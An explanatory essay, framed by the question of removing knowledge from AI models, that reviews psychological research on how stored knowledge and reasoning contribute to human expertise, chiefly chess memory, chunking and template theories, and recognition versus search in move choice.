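# Stored knowledge and reasoning as sources of human expert performance

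## The question, and what knowledge and reasoning mean here

An expert, such as a surgeon or a chess master, does reliably well at tasks that defeat most people. Part of this advantage comes from stored knowledge, which includes the facts, familiar patterns and practised methods learned over years of training. Part comes from reasoning, which the expert needs whenever a case does not quite match anything in memory. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much each contributes. The practical question is whether a strong reasoner without specialist knowledge would still perform as an expert and, if not, how far short that person would fall.

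Nobody can remove a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy and leave the rest of the surgeon's mind intact, but AI developers can try something close to this with a model. *Knowledge removal* means keeping chosen knowledge out of an AI model, either by filtering its training text or by taking the knowledge out after training, which researchers call unlearning. A developer might want a model that is good at biology in general but useless to someone making a pathogen. Whether removal achieves this depends partly on *re-derivation*, which means working out the missing knowledge from what remains, by reasoning or experiment.

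Most of the evidence comes from studies of people, done by two groups of researchers who long ignored each other. One group studied expertise and the other studied intelligence. *A Merging Theory of Expertise and Intelligence* (Horn and Masunaga, 2006) describes how both asked what the major human capabilities are and how they come about, but reached different conclusions. As a result, "knowledge" has two meanings, and a finding about one is easily mistaken for a finding about the other. In intelligence research it usually means something like vocabulary, while in expertise research it means knowledge of a particular field, such as what a chess master knows about chess.

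### Expert performance

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald define expertise in *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (2019) as a person's objective level of performance on tasks from the domain, or on a stand-in such as a ranking that reflects results. People tend to identify experts by reputation or length of service, but both are poor guides. Ericsson writes in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice on the Development of Superior Expert Performance* (2006) that long experience is necessary for very high performance but does not always produce it.

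Expert performance is therefore usually defined strictly, as superior performance that a person can reproduce on tasks representative of the field. This excludes lucky wins and feats that look impressive but have little to do with the job. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* gives the example of medical specialists, who are far more likely to diagnose a disease correctly than advanced medical students. Some fields need several tasks because, as Hambrick and colleagues point out, one musician may sight-read well and improvise badly while another does the reverse.

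Chess needs only one number, which is a large part of why psychologists like it. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, measures playing strength from game results. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76, and one with a 400-point lead has 0.91. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one.

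The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scale has no meaningful zero, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of a master's rating comes from knowledge. It does make sense to ask how many points a player would lose under some intervention. A player who lost 400 points, for example, would be expected to score about 9% against their former self.

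Studies that compare many people usually report *variance explained* instead. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Variance explained is the share of the variance in one measure that goes along with differences in another, and for a single correlation *r* it is *r* squared. For example, Hambrick and colleagues reported that among 263 players of the board game Go, scores on a test of choosing good moves correlated 0.71 with playing rank. Squaring 0.71 gives 0.50, so the test accounts for half of the variance in rank. The other half reflects measurement error and anything else the test did not capture.

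### Fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge

The standard distinction in intelligence research, between fluid and crystallized ability, dates from a 1943 paper by the psychologist Raymond Cattell. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, quotes the definitions. Fluid ability is a general ability "to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old". Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". A person first forms these habits with the help of fluid ability but can later use them without fresh insight. Cattell thought that fluid ability grows until adolescence and then slowly declines, and that an adult's best performances therefore depend on crystallized abilities.

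Brown concludes from archived letters that Cattell took over and renamed two kinds of intelligence, A and B, that the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb had proposed after testing patients who had undergone brain surgery. Hebb wrote that a person may need intellectual power to produce a superior response for the first time, but not to keep producing it afterwards.

In current terms, *fluid reasoning* (Gf) is the ability to solve new problems that prior learning does not directly answer. A typical test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker sees a grid of figures with one missing. For example, the top row might show a circle containing one line, then two, then three. The middle row does the same with squares, and the bottom row has a triangle with one line, a triangle with two, and a gap. The answer is a triangle with three lines, and having studied triangles helps little in finding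 it. *Crystallized knowledge* (Gc) is knowledge and skill acquired through learning and culture. In a typical test item, the test-taker picks the word closest in meaning to "frugal" from "generous", "thrifty", "hungry" and "plain". Someone who has never met the word "frugal" cannot reason out the answer.

Many test items draw on both knowledge and reasoning. Riverside Insights, a test publisher, classes its verbal analogies test under both Gc and Gf. That seems right, since an analogy requires the test-taker to know the words and see the relation between them.

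Cattell returned to the theory in 1963, and in 1966 he and John Horn tested it on a larger battery using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind the correlations among many tests. *Horn & Cattell (1966)* (2025), a re-analysis of their results from 297 participants, finds Gf and Gc when the analysis is limited to two factors. Adding a third factor separates out speed, and adding a fourth separates visual ability from fluid reasoning. A statistical check on the number of factors favours four, perhaps five, so "reasoning versus knowledge" simplifies a more varied set of abilities.

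The more detailed model now in general use is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which merges the Gf-Gc theory with John Carroll's three-level scheme. It has narrow abilities, such as knowing word meanings, at the bottom, broad abilities, including Gf and Gc, in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The general factor is included because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, attributes 30 to 70% of the variance between people in any test score to this factor. People who reason well usually know more too, so correlations alone can't easily separate reasoning from knowledge.

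### Why Gc tests miss most of what a specialist knows

Cattell's 1943 definition of crystallized ability (Gc) refers to habits "in a particular field", which clearly includes a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy and a chess master's knowledge of openings. The tests, however, cover more general knowledge and verbal skills. Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2000), in *Explorations of crystallized intelligence*, used five fairly standard measures of Gc: vocabulary, general information, comprehension, synonyms, and a task of producing words with given beginnings. A surgeon and a lawyer with equal schooling might get the same score on all of them.

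Intelligence tests sample content broadly and deliberately avoid material that would favour any one occupation. Ackerman and Beier point out in *Trait Complexes, Cognitive Investment, and Domain Knowledge* that an expert chef and an expert chemist find little in such a test that rewards what either of them knows. This is sensible for comparing chefs with chemists, but it is a bad way to find out what makes somebody a good chemist.

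The CHC model labels domain-specific knowledge Gkn. *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Rusche and Ziegler, 2023) cites Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew's definition of it as specialised knowledge that "not all members of a society are expected to have". In a passage reprinted in *Beyond IQ* (2018), Schneider and McGrew picture the fields of knowledge as overlapping circles. The overlap contains what everyone should know, such as reading and budgeting, while most of each circle is specialist knowledge.

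Ackerman and colleagues report that in two earlier studies Gc measures accounted for only about 50% of the variance in tests of particular subjects, a correlation of about 0.7. Those tests covered academic subjects at roughly the level of a first college course. Gc probably matches a surgeon's working knowledge even less closely, though these studies did not measure it. Ackerman (2000) used the metaphor in the title *Domain-Specific Knowledge as the "Dark Matter" of Adult Intelligence* because adults have a large amount of knowledge that the usual tests do not detect.

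Purpose-built knowledge tests help only a little. In the German test by Rusche and Ziegler, each participant answered three questions in each of 19 subject areas. Three questions are enough to distinguish someone who has studied chemistry from someone who has not, but not to rank chemists. So when a study finds that "crystallized intelligence" weakly predicts some expert skill, that is almost no evidence about how much the experts' knowledge of their own field matters.

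That specialist store, *domain knowledge*, is itself a mixture. Five kinds matter for what follows.

| Kind | In surgery | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which artery usually supplies the gallbladder | King and rook can beat a lone king |
| Patterns | The look of inflamed tissue | A castled king behind three unmoved pawns |
| Principles | Blood flow falls steeply as a vessel narrows | The side with less space gains from exchanging pieces |
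| Procedures | The order of steps in removing a gallbladder | The method for forcing mate with king and rook |
| Tacit know-how | How hard to pull on tissue before it tears | A feel for which positions need long calculation |

Psychologists use the term *chunk* for a familiar pattern that a player recognises as one unit. Tacit know-how is knowledge that a person uses but has not written down, and often cannot. Written tests capture facts well and principles tolerably, but they are much worse at capturing patterns and tacit know-how. The same is true of textbooks and any other text.

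### Three claims inside "expertise is mostly knowledge"

Researchers who say that expertise is mostly knowledge may have any of these in mind:

1. Differences in knowledge explain most of the differences in performance between experts.
2. Without the knowledge, performance collapses.
3. A reasoner who lacks the knowledge cannot rebuild it.

Correlational studies provide evidence about differences between experts, but a simple calculation shows why we can't use these correlations to infer how far performance would collapse if experts lost their stored knowledge, or how well they could rebuild their performance afterward.

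Suppose performance is K × R, where K is a person's knowledge and R is their reasoning. In a group of experts, K ranges evenly from 1 to 10 and R ranges evenly from 0.9 to 1.1, with no connection between the two. Differences in K then account for 98.2% of the variance in performance, differences in R account for 1.5%, and the interaction between them accounts for the rest. A psychologist who measured this group would report that expertise is almost entirely knowledge. Yet everyone's performance would fall to zero if R did, and halving everyone's R would halve their performance while leaving the percentages unchanged.

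This is because variance explained depends on how much people differ, and a factor that everyone needs but has in equal amounts produces no differences. In a more mixed group, where R ranges from 0.1 to 1.9, K's share drops to about 40% and R's rises to about 49%, even though the formula is the same and knowledge matters to each person as much as before.

In the K × R world, performance falls to zero without knowledge. But under a different formula, knowledge can explain all of the differences between experts while adding little to how well any of them perform. If performance is 100 + K, where the 100 comes from a reasoning ability that everyone in the group shares, then experts differ only because of K. Yet removing K completely lowers average performance only from 105.5 to 100, a loss of about 5%.

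A factor can also be essential while explaining little of the variance. If performance is K × R and everyone has nearly the same knowledge, with K between 9 and 11 while R ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, knowledge explains about 4% of the variance, but performance without it is still zero. Licensed professions may be similar, since everyone in them has passed similar examinations. *Rethinking Expertise* (Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing, 2015) summarises a meta-analysis in which deliberate practice, meaning effortful activity designed to improve performance, explained 26% of the differences in performance in games and 1% in professions. The 1% figure does not mean that an untrained person could do nearly all of a pilot's job.

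Researchers could settle whether expert performance collapses without stored knowledge by removing that knowledge, or making it useless, and measuring how performance changes. Correlations can suggest where to look, but they can't replace the experiment.

Even a collapse need not last, because the reasoner may rebuild what is missing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) mentions the problem of colouring the points of a network with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A theorem states that this is possible exactly when the network contains no closed loop with an odd number of lines. Anyone who knows the theorem can answer "impossible" on spotting a triangle. Someone who does not know it can colour one point red, its neighbours blue and their neighbours red, and carry on until two joined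 points have the same colour or every point is coloured. This takes longer, but it gives the same answer, so the person can still solve the problem without the theorem.

Principles make rebuilding easier because each one covers many facts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this in AI systems. A network can seem only to memorise its training examples for a long time, and then sometimes switches abruptly to a compact mechanism that also works on new examples. If someone then deletes a single memorised fact from the network, the mechanism may well produce it again.

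How much an expert can work out by reasoning alone depends on the field. Everything in the chess column of the table except the feel for positions follows from the rules of the game, given enough calculation. A player who had never heard that a king and rook beat a lone king could work it out with a board and some patience. But anatomical facts, such as which artery supplies the gallbladder, have to be discovered by observation.

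## Memory experiments: what chess masters and other experts have stored

Chess masters could in principle work everything out from the rules, but they also know a lot about what positions normally look like. The best-known evidence is a memory test that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published in 1946. He showed players positions from master games they had not seen, each for between 2 and 15 seconds, and then asked them to rebuild the position from memory on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, while the weakest player, a good amateur, barely managed 50%. De Groot had found almost no difference in how far ahead these players searched, so he concluded that masters differ from amateurs mainly in what they know.

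### Chase and Simon's three players

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether masters just have good memories. They compared a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur, rated between 1800 and 2000) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it. Some positions came from real games, about 20 moves in, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. For others, Chase and Simon put the pieces from a real position on random squares.

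The master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the real middle-game positions, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. On the random positions, all three did worse than the beginner had done on the real ones, and the master had no advantage. A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of position, so the master's advantage depended on arrangements that occur in chess.

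The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players typically recalled. The master complained that some positions looked unreasonable or were in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon then tried nine positions from a puzzle book, none of them in mid-exchange, and the three players scored 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognised four of the nine games within a second, but this made little difference to the score, which was 83% on those four and 79% on the other five.

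Chase and Simon also wanted to know what units the players remembered, so they filmed them and timed the gaps between pieces. When players copied a position that stayed in view, they usually placed each piece from a single glance within two seconds of the one before. Chase and Simon used the same limit to mark the edges of chunks in the memory task. Neighbouring pieces within a chunk tended to defend each other, stand on adjacent squares, or share a colour or type. Pieces separated by a longer pause had most of these relations about as often as expected by chance. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their pawns, and clusters of same-coloured pieces such as two connected rooks.

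The first chunk that the master recalled from a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. The master also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 compared with 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon had not expected this second difference, because if everyone can hold about the same number of chunks, the master's whole advantage should come from having larger ones.

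### How a stored pattern can lead to a move

Chase and Simon's explanation, chunking theory, works like this:

1. The player looks at a group of pieces. A series of very fast tests (is there a king on g1, where White's king usually ends up after castling? is there a pawn on g2?) leads to a matching pattern in long-term memory, much as a botanical key leads to the name of a plant.
2. The player keeps a pointer to that pattern in *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one time. The pointer takes up the same room whether the pattern has two pieces or six.
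3. To rebuild the position, the player follows each pointer back to long-term memory and reads off the pieces.
4. To choose a move, the player uses the other information attached to the pattern. For example, a weakness around Black's castled king may immediately suggest taking the pawn on h7 with a bishop.
5. The player imagines making the move and looks for familiar patterns in the new position, which suggest further moves.

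Suppose working memory has room for five pointers. A master whose pointers each lead to four or five pieces can rebuild 20 pieces or more. A beginner who needs one pointer per piece can rebuild about five, which is close to what Chase and Simon's beginner managed.

*Recognition* is finding a good action by matching the situation to something stored, while *search* is finding one by working through possible actions and their consequences. In chunking theory, players use recognition to choose which moves are worth searching.

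In this theory, storing a new chunk also takes time, about eight seconds according to Gobet. A five-second look is therefore too short to learn one, so whatever a master can rebuild afterward must depend on patterns learned earlier.

### How many patterns?

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a computer program, MAPP, that implemented the memory part of the theory. It recalled more than Class A players but less than masters. Simon and Gilmartin then estimated by extrapolation that 10,000 to 100,000 patterns would account for a grandmaster's recall. Other writers usually quote 50,000, which is roughly the number of words a competent English speaker knows.

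The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the estimate of 50,000 patterns was far too high. A knight defended by a pawn is arguably the same pattern wherever it stands and whichever side owns it. Holding argued that if players store patterns in this general form, about 2,500 would be enough. If a player lost this knowledge, 2,500 general patterns would be much easier to replace than 50,000 specific ones.

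Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested Holding's idea with mirror images. Swapping left and right keeps every attack and defence but puts most of the pieces on unfamiliar squares. A player who has stored only the relations between pieces should remember the mirrored position as well as the original. Gobet and Simon also flipped positions from top to bottom, which swaps White's and Black's set-ups, and made another version with both changes.

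They first gave the task to CHREST, a program that learns chunks by scanning positions from grandmaster games and stores each pattern with the exact squares its pieces occupy. They tested it on 50 new positions at intervals as it grew to 70,000 patterns. Then they tested 25 players, who saw each position for five seconds. The table gives the percentage of pieces recalled.

| | Original, or colours swapped | Left and right swapped |
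|---|---|---|
| 5 masters (average rating 2395) | 77.3 | 62.9 |
| 11 experts (2146) | 49.7 | 38.6 |
| 9 Class A players (1890) | 34.5 | 27.5 |
| CHREST, averaged over all its sizes | 64.3 | 52.9 |

Swapping left and right lowered the players' recall by 10.3 percentage points on average and CHREST's by 11.4. At each level, players recalled about a fifth less than they otherwise would have. Castling is probably a large part of the reason. In a database of 10,500 games, White's king was on the king's side after 20 moves in 82% of games and on the queen's side in only 10%, so the mirror image puts most kings where players seldom see them.

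Pertti Saariluoma, a Finnish psychologist, found a larger effect by cutting positions into quarters. When he moved two of the quarters to different parts of the board, players remembered the pieces in those quarters very badly. But they remembered a combination of quarters from four different games about as well as a real position if each quarter stayed in its original corner, even though the board as a whole made no sense as a game.

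So players do store locations, and Holding's figure of 2,500 is probably too low. The evidence that they store colour is weaker, since they recalled colour-swapped positions about as well as the originals. But Gobet and Simon point out that MAPP already counted identical white and black patterns as one, so ignoring colour would not shrink the estimate.

These figures are estimates rather than direct counts. In CHREST, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so going from 5,000 chunks to 50,000 added as many percentage points as going from 500 to 5,000. A small error in recall therefore produces a large error in the number of chunks inferred from it. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) cites a later estimate of as many as 300,000 chunks. The evidence supports little more precision than "tens of thousands, possibly more".

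### Templates

Chunking theory had two real weaknesses, and Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, concede both of them to Holding.

First, masters forget positions too slowly to be storing them only as a few pointers in working memory, which a distracting task should wipe out. When Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, in some cases while doing another task, their recall dropped by only 6 to 8%. Masters can also look at four or five positions in a row, for five seconds each, and then rebuild a good part of every one, which is more than a handful of small chunks can hold.

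The second weakness is that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, had 12 people do the task both with real chess pieces and on a computer. In the recall task, the masters' largest chunks were typically 7.5 pieces with the real set and 14.8 on the screen. This is probably because a hand can hold only a few pieces, so players with a real set had to stop to pick up more, and the pause looked like the end of a chunk. On the computer, players recalled fewer than three chunks per position, while chunking theory had allowed for about seven.

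In Gobet and Simon's revised theory, a chunk for a common type of position can grow into a *template*, a large chunk with open slots that the player fills with details of the current position. For example, a template for a well-known line of the Caro-Kann Defence, a popular reply to White's king-pawn opening, has a core of about a dozen pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares. Its slots are for things that vary, such as where a particular bishop has gone. Filling a slot takes less than a second, while storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds. The template can also contain typical plans and good moves.

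Templates deal with both problems. A master who has one template for each board needs only a few pointers to remember several boards. The details in the slots are already in long-term memory, so a distracting task does not erase them. However, Gobet and Simon suggest that a template may take hours to learn and that masters have several thousand.

Gobet and Simon designed templates to fit these results, so the good fit is only modest support for the theory. The theory also predicted one result that nobody expected, which is better evidence.

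### Random positions again

Chess masters remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although psychology textbooks long repeated Chase and Simon's finding that they are no better than beginners. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) describes how the computer model CHREST led to the prediction of this small advantage. The more chunks CHREST had, the more it recalled of a random position, because a larger store is more likely to contain a pattern that has turned up by accident. When Gobet and Simon went through the published experiments, they found that masters had placed 5.5 pieces on average and the weakest players 2.6. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect the difference reliably.

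Experts in other fields also recall shuffled material from their field better than novices do. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 55 experiments with such material, including bridge hands, musical notes and lines of computer code. Experts did better than novices in 49 of them. In the 28 samples with enough data, with 903 people in total, the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. Studies with weak results are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.29. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variance in recall that expertise accounts for, which is about 17% before the correction and 8% after it.

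If experts remember chunks, or small familiar groups of pieces, they should have a small advantage on shuffled boards, because a few pieces will still form such groups by luck. Shuffling destroys everything large in a position, including the opening it came from and both sides' plans, so experts who remembered only such things would have no advantage. Experts who could quickly store every piece separately should remember a shuffled board almost as well as a real one.

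These studies do not rule out that experts also have slightly better memories in general, but that could not explain much of their advantage on real material. Gobet and Clarkson's masters recalled 70% of game positions and their novices 17%, compared with 22% and 14% of random positions. Even if general memory accounted for the whole eight-point gap on random positions, most of the 53-point gap on game positions would remain unexplained.

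### Memorised openings

Researchers have to infer chunks from pauses and simulations, but opening moves are a more direct record of what players know, because players who know an opening follow it. Chassy and Gobet used the chess program Fritz to find when a player first left "theory", the catalogue of known opening moves, in each of 76,562 games from 2008. Players rated 1600 to 1799 left theory after an average of 14.3 *ply* (single moves by one side), and masters after an average of 18.0.

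Four ply sounds like a small difference, but the number of possible games grows very quickly. Suppose that a player prepares one reply to everything and that the opponent always has *n* sensible options. With White, the player learns one first move, *n* replies to it, one answer to each reply, *n* replies to each answer, and so on. Over 18 ply, the number of moves to learn, counting both sides' moves, is

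1 + 2(n + n² + … + n⁸) + n⁹

With Black, it is 2(n + n² + … + n⁹). If *n* is 3, the totals are 39,364 for White and 59,046 for Black. Together they come to 98,410, which is the source of Chassy and Gobet's estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. If *n* is 2, the combined total is 3,577, which is smaller by a factor of more than 27. Chassy and Gobet assumed the value of *n* and directly measured only the depth.

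Still, the figure of 100,000 is not absurd. In an earlier study, two strong masters were 97% and 89% accurate at telling whether positions came from their own games. Chassy and Gobet calculate from this that each had memorised at least 30,000 ply of their own games.

A player might also find a book move by thinking, so it is harder to know whether every one came from memory. Chassy and Gobet reply that someone choosing at random among the moves a master might play would have roughly a 1 in 26,000 chance of staying in theory for 18 ply. But good players don't choose at random, so this calculation doesn't show how many of the moves they could have found for themselves.

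Chassy and Gobet also describe opening knowledge as compiled search. Many players worked out opening moves over decades of games and analysis, and a modern master learns the results without repeating the work. A strong enough reasoner could therefore re-derive opening theory given a great deal of time, but tournament players have only a few hours, and their opponents have usually studied it.

### Rival accounts of expert memory

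Three other theories accept that experts have a large store of knowledge but describe it differently.

Holding's own theory is called SEEK, for search, evaluation and knowledge. It says that masters search better than weaker players, judge the resulting positions better and know more. It also says that they remember the gist of a position, often in words, as a set of themes or as a variation on a typical case. Some experiments fit this well. Players who had to judge a position and find the best move later remembered it better than players who had only counted the pieces on light and dark squares, unless the players knew that a memory test was coming.

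However, the emphasis on words looks wrong. Gobet describes an experiment in which players did a second task while looking at positions. A verbal task hardly affected their recall, while a visual and spatial one cut it by more than two thirds. Masters can also place about 70% of the pieces after seeing a position for one second, which leaves little time to compose a description.

Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed *long-term working memory* in 1995. They argued that experts build a retrieval structure, a stable set of mental cues that lets them put new information straight into long-term memory and find it again. For chess, this would be something like a mental board with 64 labelled squares. The best evidence comes from one strong player who memorised a 40-move game without seeing a board. When the experimenters named a square, the player took about two seconds to say what stood on it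 and was right more than 95% of the time.

But a mental board should work for random positions too, and masters recall only about 17 of 26 randomly placed pieces even after a minute. Ericsson and Kintsch could answer that experts store whole patterns in the structure rather than single pieces. Gobet objects that recognising patterns would then explain most of the recall. He also turned the theory into a computer program. Gobet and colleagues report that the program's recall ranged from 10% to 100% depending on its settings, so the theory allows nearly every result and is very hard to test.

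The third rival, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang's constraint attunement hypothesis, focuses more on the material being remembered than on mental processes. It holds that experts become sensitive to the constraints that matter for their goals, and have a memory advantage when the material obeys those constraints. Vicente and Wang pointed out that even shuffled chess positions obey some rules, such as having one white king and at most eight black pawns. They argued that the masters' advantage should disappear if those rules were removed too. Gobet and Waters (2003), in *The role of constraints in expert memory*, tested this with 36 players, randomising both the choice of pieces and their squares. Stronger players still remembered more. The difference was smaller than with ordinary shuffled positions, as CHREST had predicted.

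Gobet is an author of template theory and contributed to nearly all of these replies, so they are not neutral. But his side's predictions have been more exact, and several have come true. The disagreement that matters most for what an expert would lose without stored knowledge is about how specific that knowledge is. The mirror-image and shuffling experiments are good evidence that much of it is very specific.

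### Experts also store principles

Holding was right that some of what experts know is more abstract. In one experiment, players had to work out a hidden chess position by asking questions. Weak players asked where individual pieces stood, while experts asked about plans, who was better, and how the game had gone so far.

In the classic example, from 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked advanced physics students and beginners to sort textbook problems into groups by how they would solve them. According to Gobet, this line of research found that experts organise problems at a more abstract level, while novices attend mostly to surface features. A novice might group two problems because both have a block on a ramp, while an expert might group one of them with a problem about a spring because conservation of energy solves both.

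Knowledge of this kind would be easier to recover after partial forgetting than a store of separate patterns. A physicist who forgot the solution to the ramp problem but remembered conservation of energy could work it out again, while a chess player who forgot what a dangerous attack looks like would have no comparably short rule to rebuild it from. However, the sorting task shows only how experts classify problems, and solving them takes further steps.

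### Remembering a position and playing it well

The memory experiments are strong evidence that masters have stored a great many patterns, but much weaker evidence that these patterns produce good moves. Players don't need to remember where the pieces are during a game, because they can see the board. And anyone who spends ten years looking at chess positions will become familiar with them, even if playing strength comes from something else.

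One player's results show how loosely recall and playing strength can be connected. Charness tested him twice, nine years apart, while his rating rose from about 1600 to just over 2400. With an 800-point lead, he would be expected to score 99% against his former self. But he was already close to perfect on the recall task the first time, so his recall score had almost no room to rise. His chunks did become larger and fewer, which fits chunking theory.

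In 1982, Holding and Robert Reynolds found more direct evidence that skill can improve players' moves without measurably improving their memory for the position. They showed random positions to players ranging from novices to experts and found that recall did not increase with skill. When the players had to find the best move in the same positions, the stronger ones searched more effectively.

Gobet and Simon answer that players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one in front of them. A random position may start to look familiar a few moves ahead, and a memory test on the starting position would miss this. If they are right, recall of the starting position cannot show how much recognition contributes to a move, and researchers have to study how players choose moves.

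## Experiments on move choice: recognition against search

De Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move, and found that masters search hardly any further ahead than amateurs. He gave each player an unfamiliar position and asked for the best move, as in a tournament game. He then counted the first moves and positions the player mentioned, and noted how many ply ahead those positions were. His grandmasters were among the best in the world and chose much better moves than strong amateurs, but they looked at about as many positions.

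Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the test with 48 Swiss players, using a position in which the right capture wins for White. Move quality runs from 0 (losing) to 5 (winning). "Experts" here are players rated about 2000 to 2200, and Class B players are rated 1600 to 1800.

| Players | Move quality | Minutes taken | First moves considered | Positions searched | Average depth (ply) |
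|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's 5 grandmasters | 4.8 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 |
| De Groot's 5 experts | 2.6 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 |
| 12 Swiss masters | 4.6 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| 12 Swiss experts | 3.3 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
| 12 Swiss Class A players | 2.3 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
| 12 Swiss Class B players | 2.5 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

Stronger players look further ahead, but not by much. Average search depth rose by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points, close to the 0.5 ply that Charness found in 1981 with weaker players. The Swiss masters were rated about 620 points above the Class B players, enough for an expected score of 97% against them, yet they looked only about two ply further. De Groot mainly compared grandmasters with players who were already strong, and he had only five of each, so he could easily have missed a difference of this size.

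The three stronger Swiss groups searched almost the same number of positions. The masters searched deeper than the Class A players because they considered about half as many first moves.

The strongest players do not always search the deepest. In 1990 Saariluoma gave players ten minutes to find a move in tactical positions. Masters rated around 2200 searched 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster searched only 23, and less deeply. In 2004 Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet used much harder positions and found that stronger players searched far more and far deeper, with some figures ten times those of earlier studies. According to Chassy and Gobet, Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is complex and they have time. De Groot's result was probably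 due in part to the positions he used.

Gobet also checked whether the amount of search explained who found good moves. Rating accounted for 29% of the variance in move quality, and still accounted for 18% after he controlled for average depth, maximum depth and number of positions. He thinks pattern recognition probably explains much of the remainder. It may, but these measures cover only the amount of search, so some of the remainder could come from searching more accurately.

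### The argument from speed chess

If masters rely mainly on recognition, they should still play well when they have almost no time to search. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, applied this argument to Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, and found that he played only slightly below his usual level in simultaneous games against about half a dozen strong opponents. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, question the word "slightly". The drop was about 100 rating points, which would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to around tenth. A player who loses 100 points has an expected score of 36% against their former self.

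The best-known version of the argument uses blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared results from three samples of blitz tournaments with the players' normal ratings. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Recognition is fast and search is slow.
2. Five minutes is about 7.5 seconds a move in a 40-move game, which leaves little time for search.
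3. Differences in blitz results therefore come mostly from differences in fast processes such as recognition.
4. Blitz results closely match normal ratings.
5. So fast processes account for most of the differences in normal chess skill.

Burns found that performance in blitz chess accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9, although blitz players had less than 5% of the normal time. Burns still calls the importance of search undoubted.

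Chang and Lane dispute the second premise in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016). They found that blitz players spend considerable time on a few key moves and play the rest very quickly. According to *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), some single moves took more than a minute and a half, over 30% of a player's time for the game. Chang and Lane also found that stronger players calculated more, and more accurately, than weaker ones. In *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (2018), they suggest that players in simultaneous games probably save their time for key moves too.

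An average of 7.5 seconds a move is misleading because a player can spend much longer on some moves than on others. If a player spends one second on each of nine memorised opening moves and three seconds on each of 25 routine moves, that takes 84 seconds and leaves 216 for the other six moves, or 36 seconds each. That still isn't long, as the Swiss masters mentioned only about five positions a minute, or three in 36 seconds, though people surely think faster than they talk.

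Much larger data support the idea that players save time for the moves that need it. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.49 million games from the chess website Lichess. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to choose a move after a very shallow search (depth 1) and after a much deeper one (depth 15). They then calculated how much the deeper search would improve the player's chances:

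ΔU = U(move chosen by the deep search) − U(move chosen by the shallow search)

Here *U* is the estimated probability of winning after the move, disregarding the clock. If both searches choose the same move, ΔU is zero.

Players thought longer when ΔU was larger, under all 11 time limits. As ΔU went from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. Thinking time followed ΔU more closely in stronger players, although Russek and colleagues call this difference modest.

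Players can't know what a calculation will show before they do it, so strong players may recognise which kinds of position need thought. But a player might also start calculating, run into a problem and take longer because of it. The timings alone don't distinguish these explanations.

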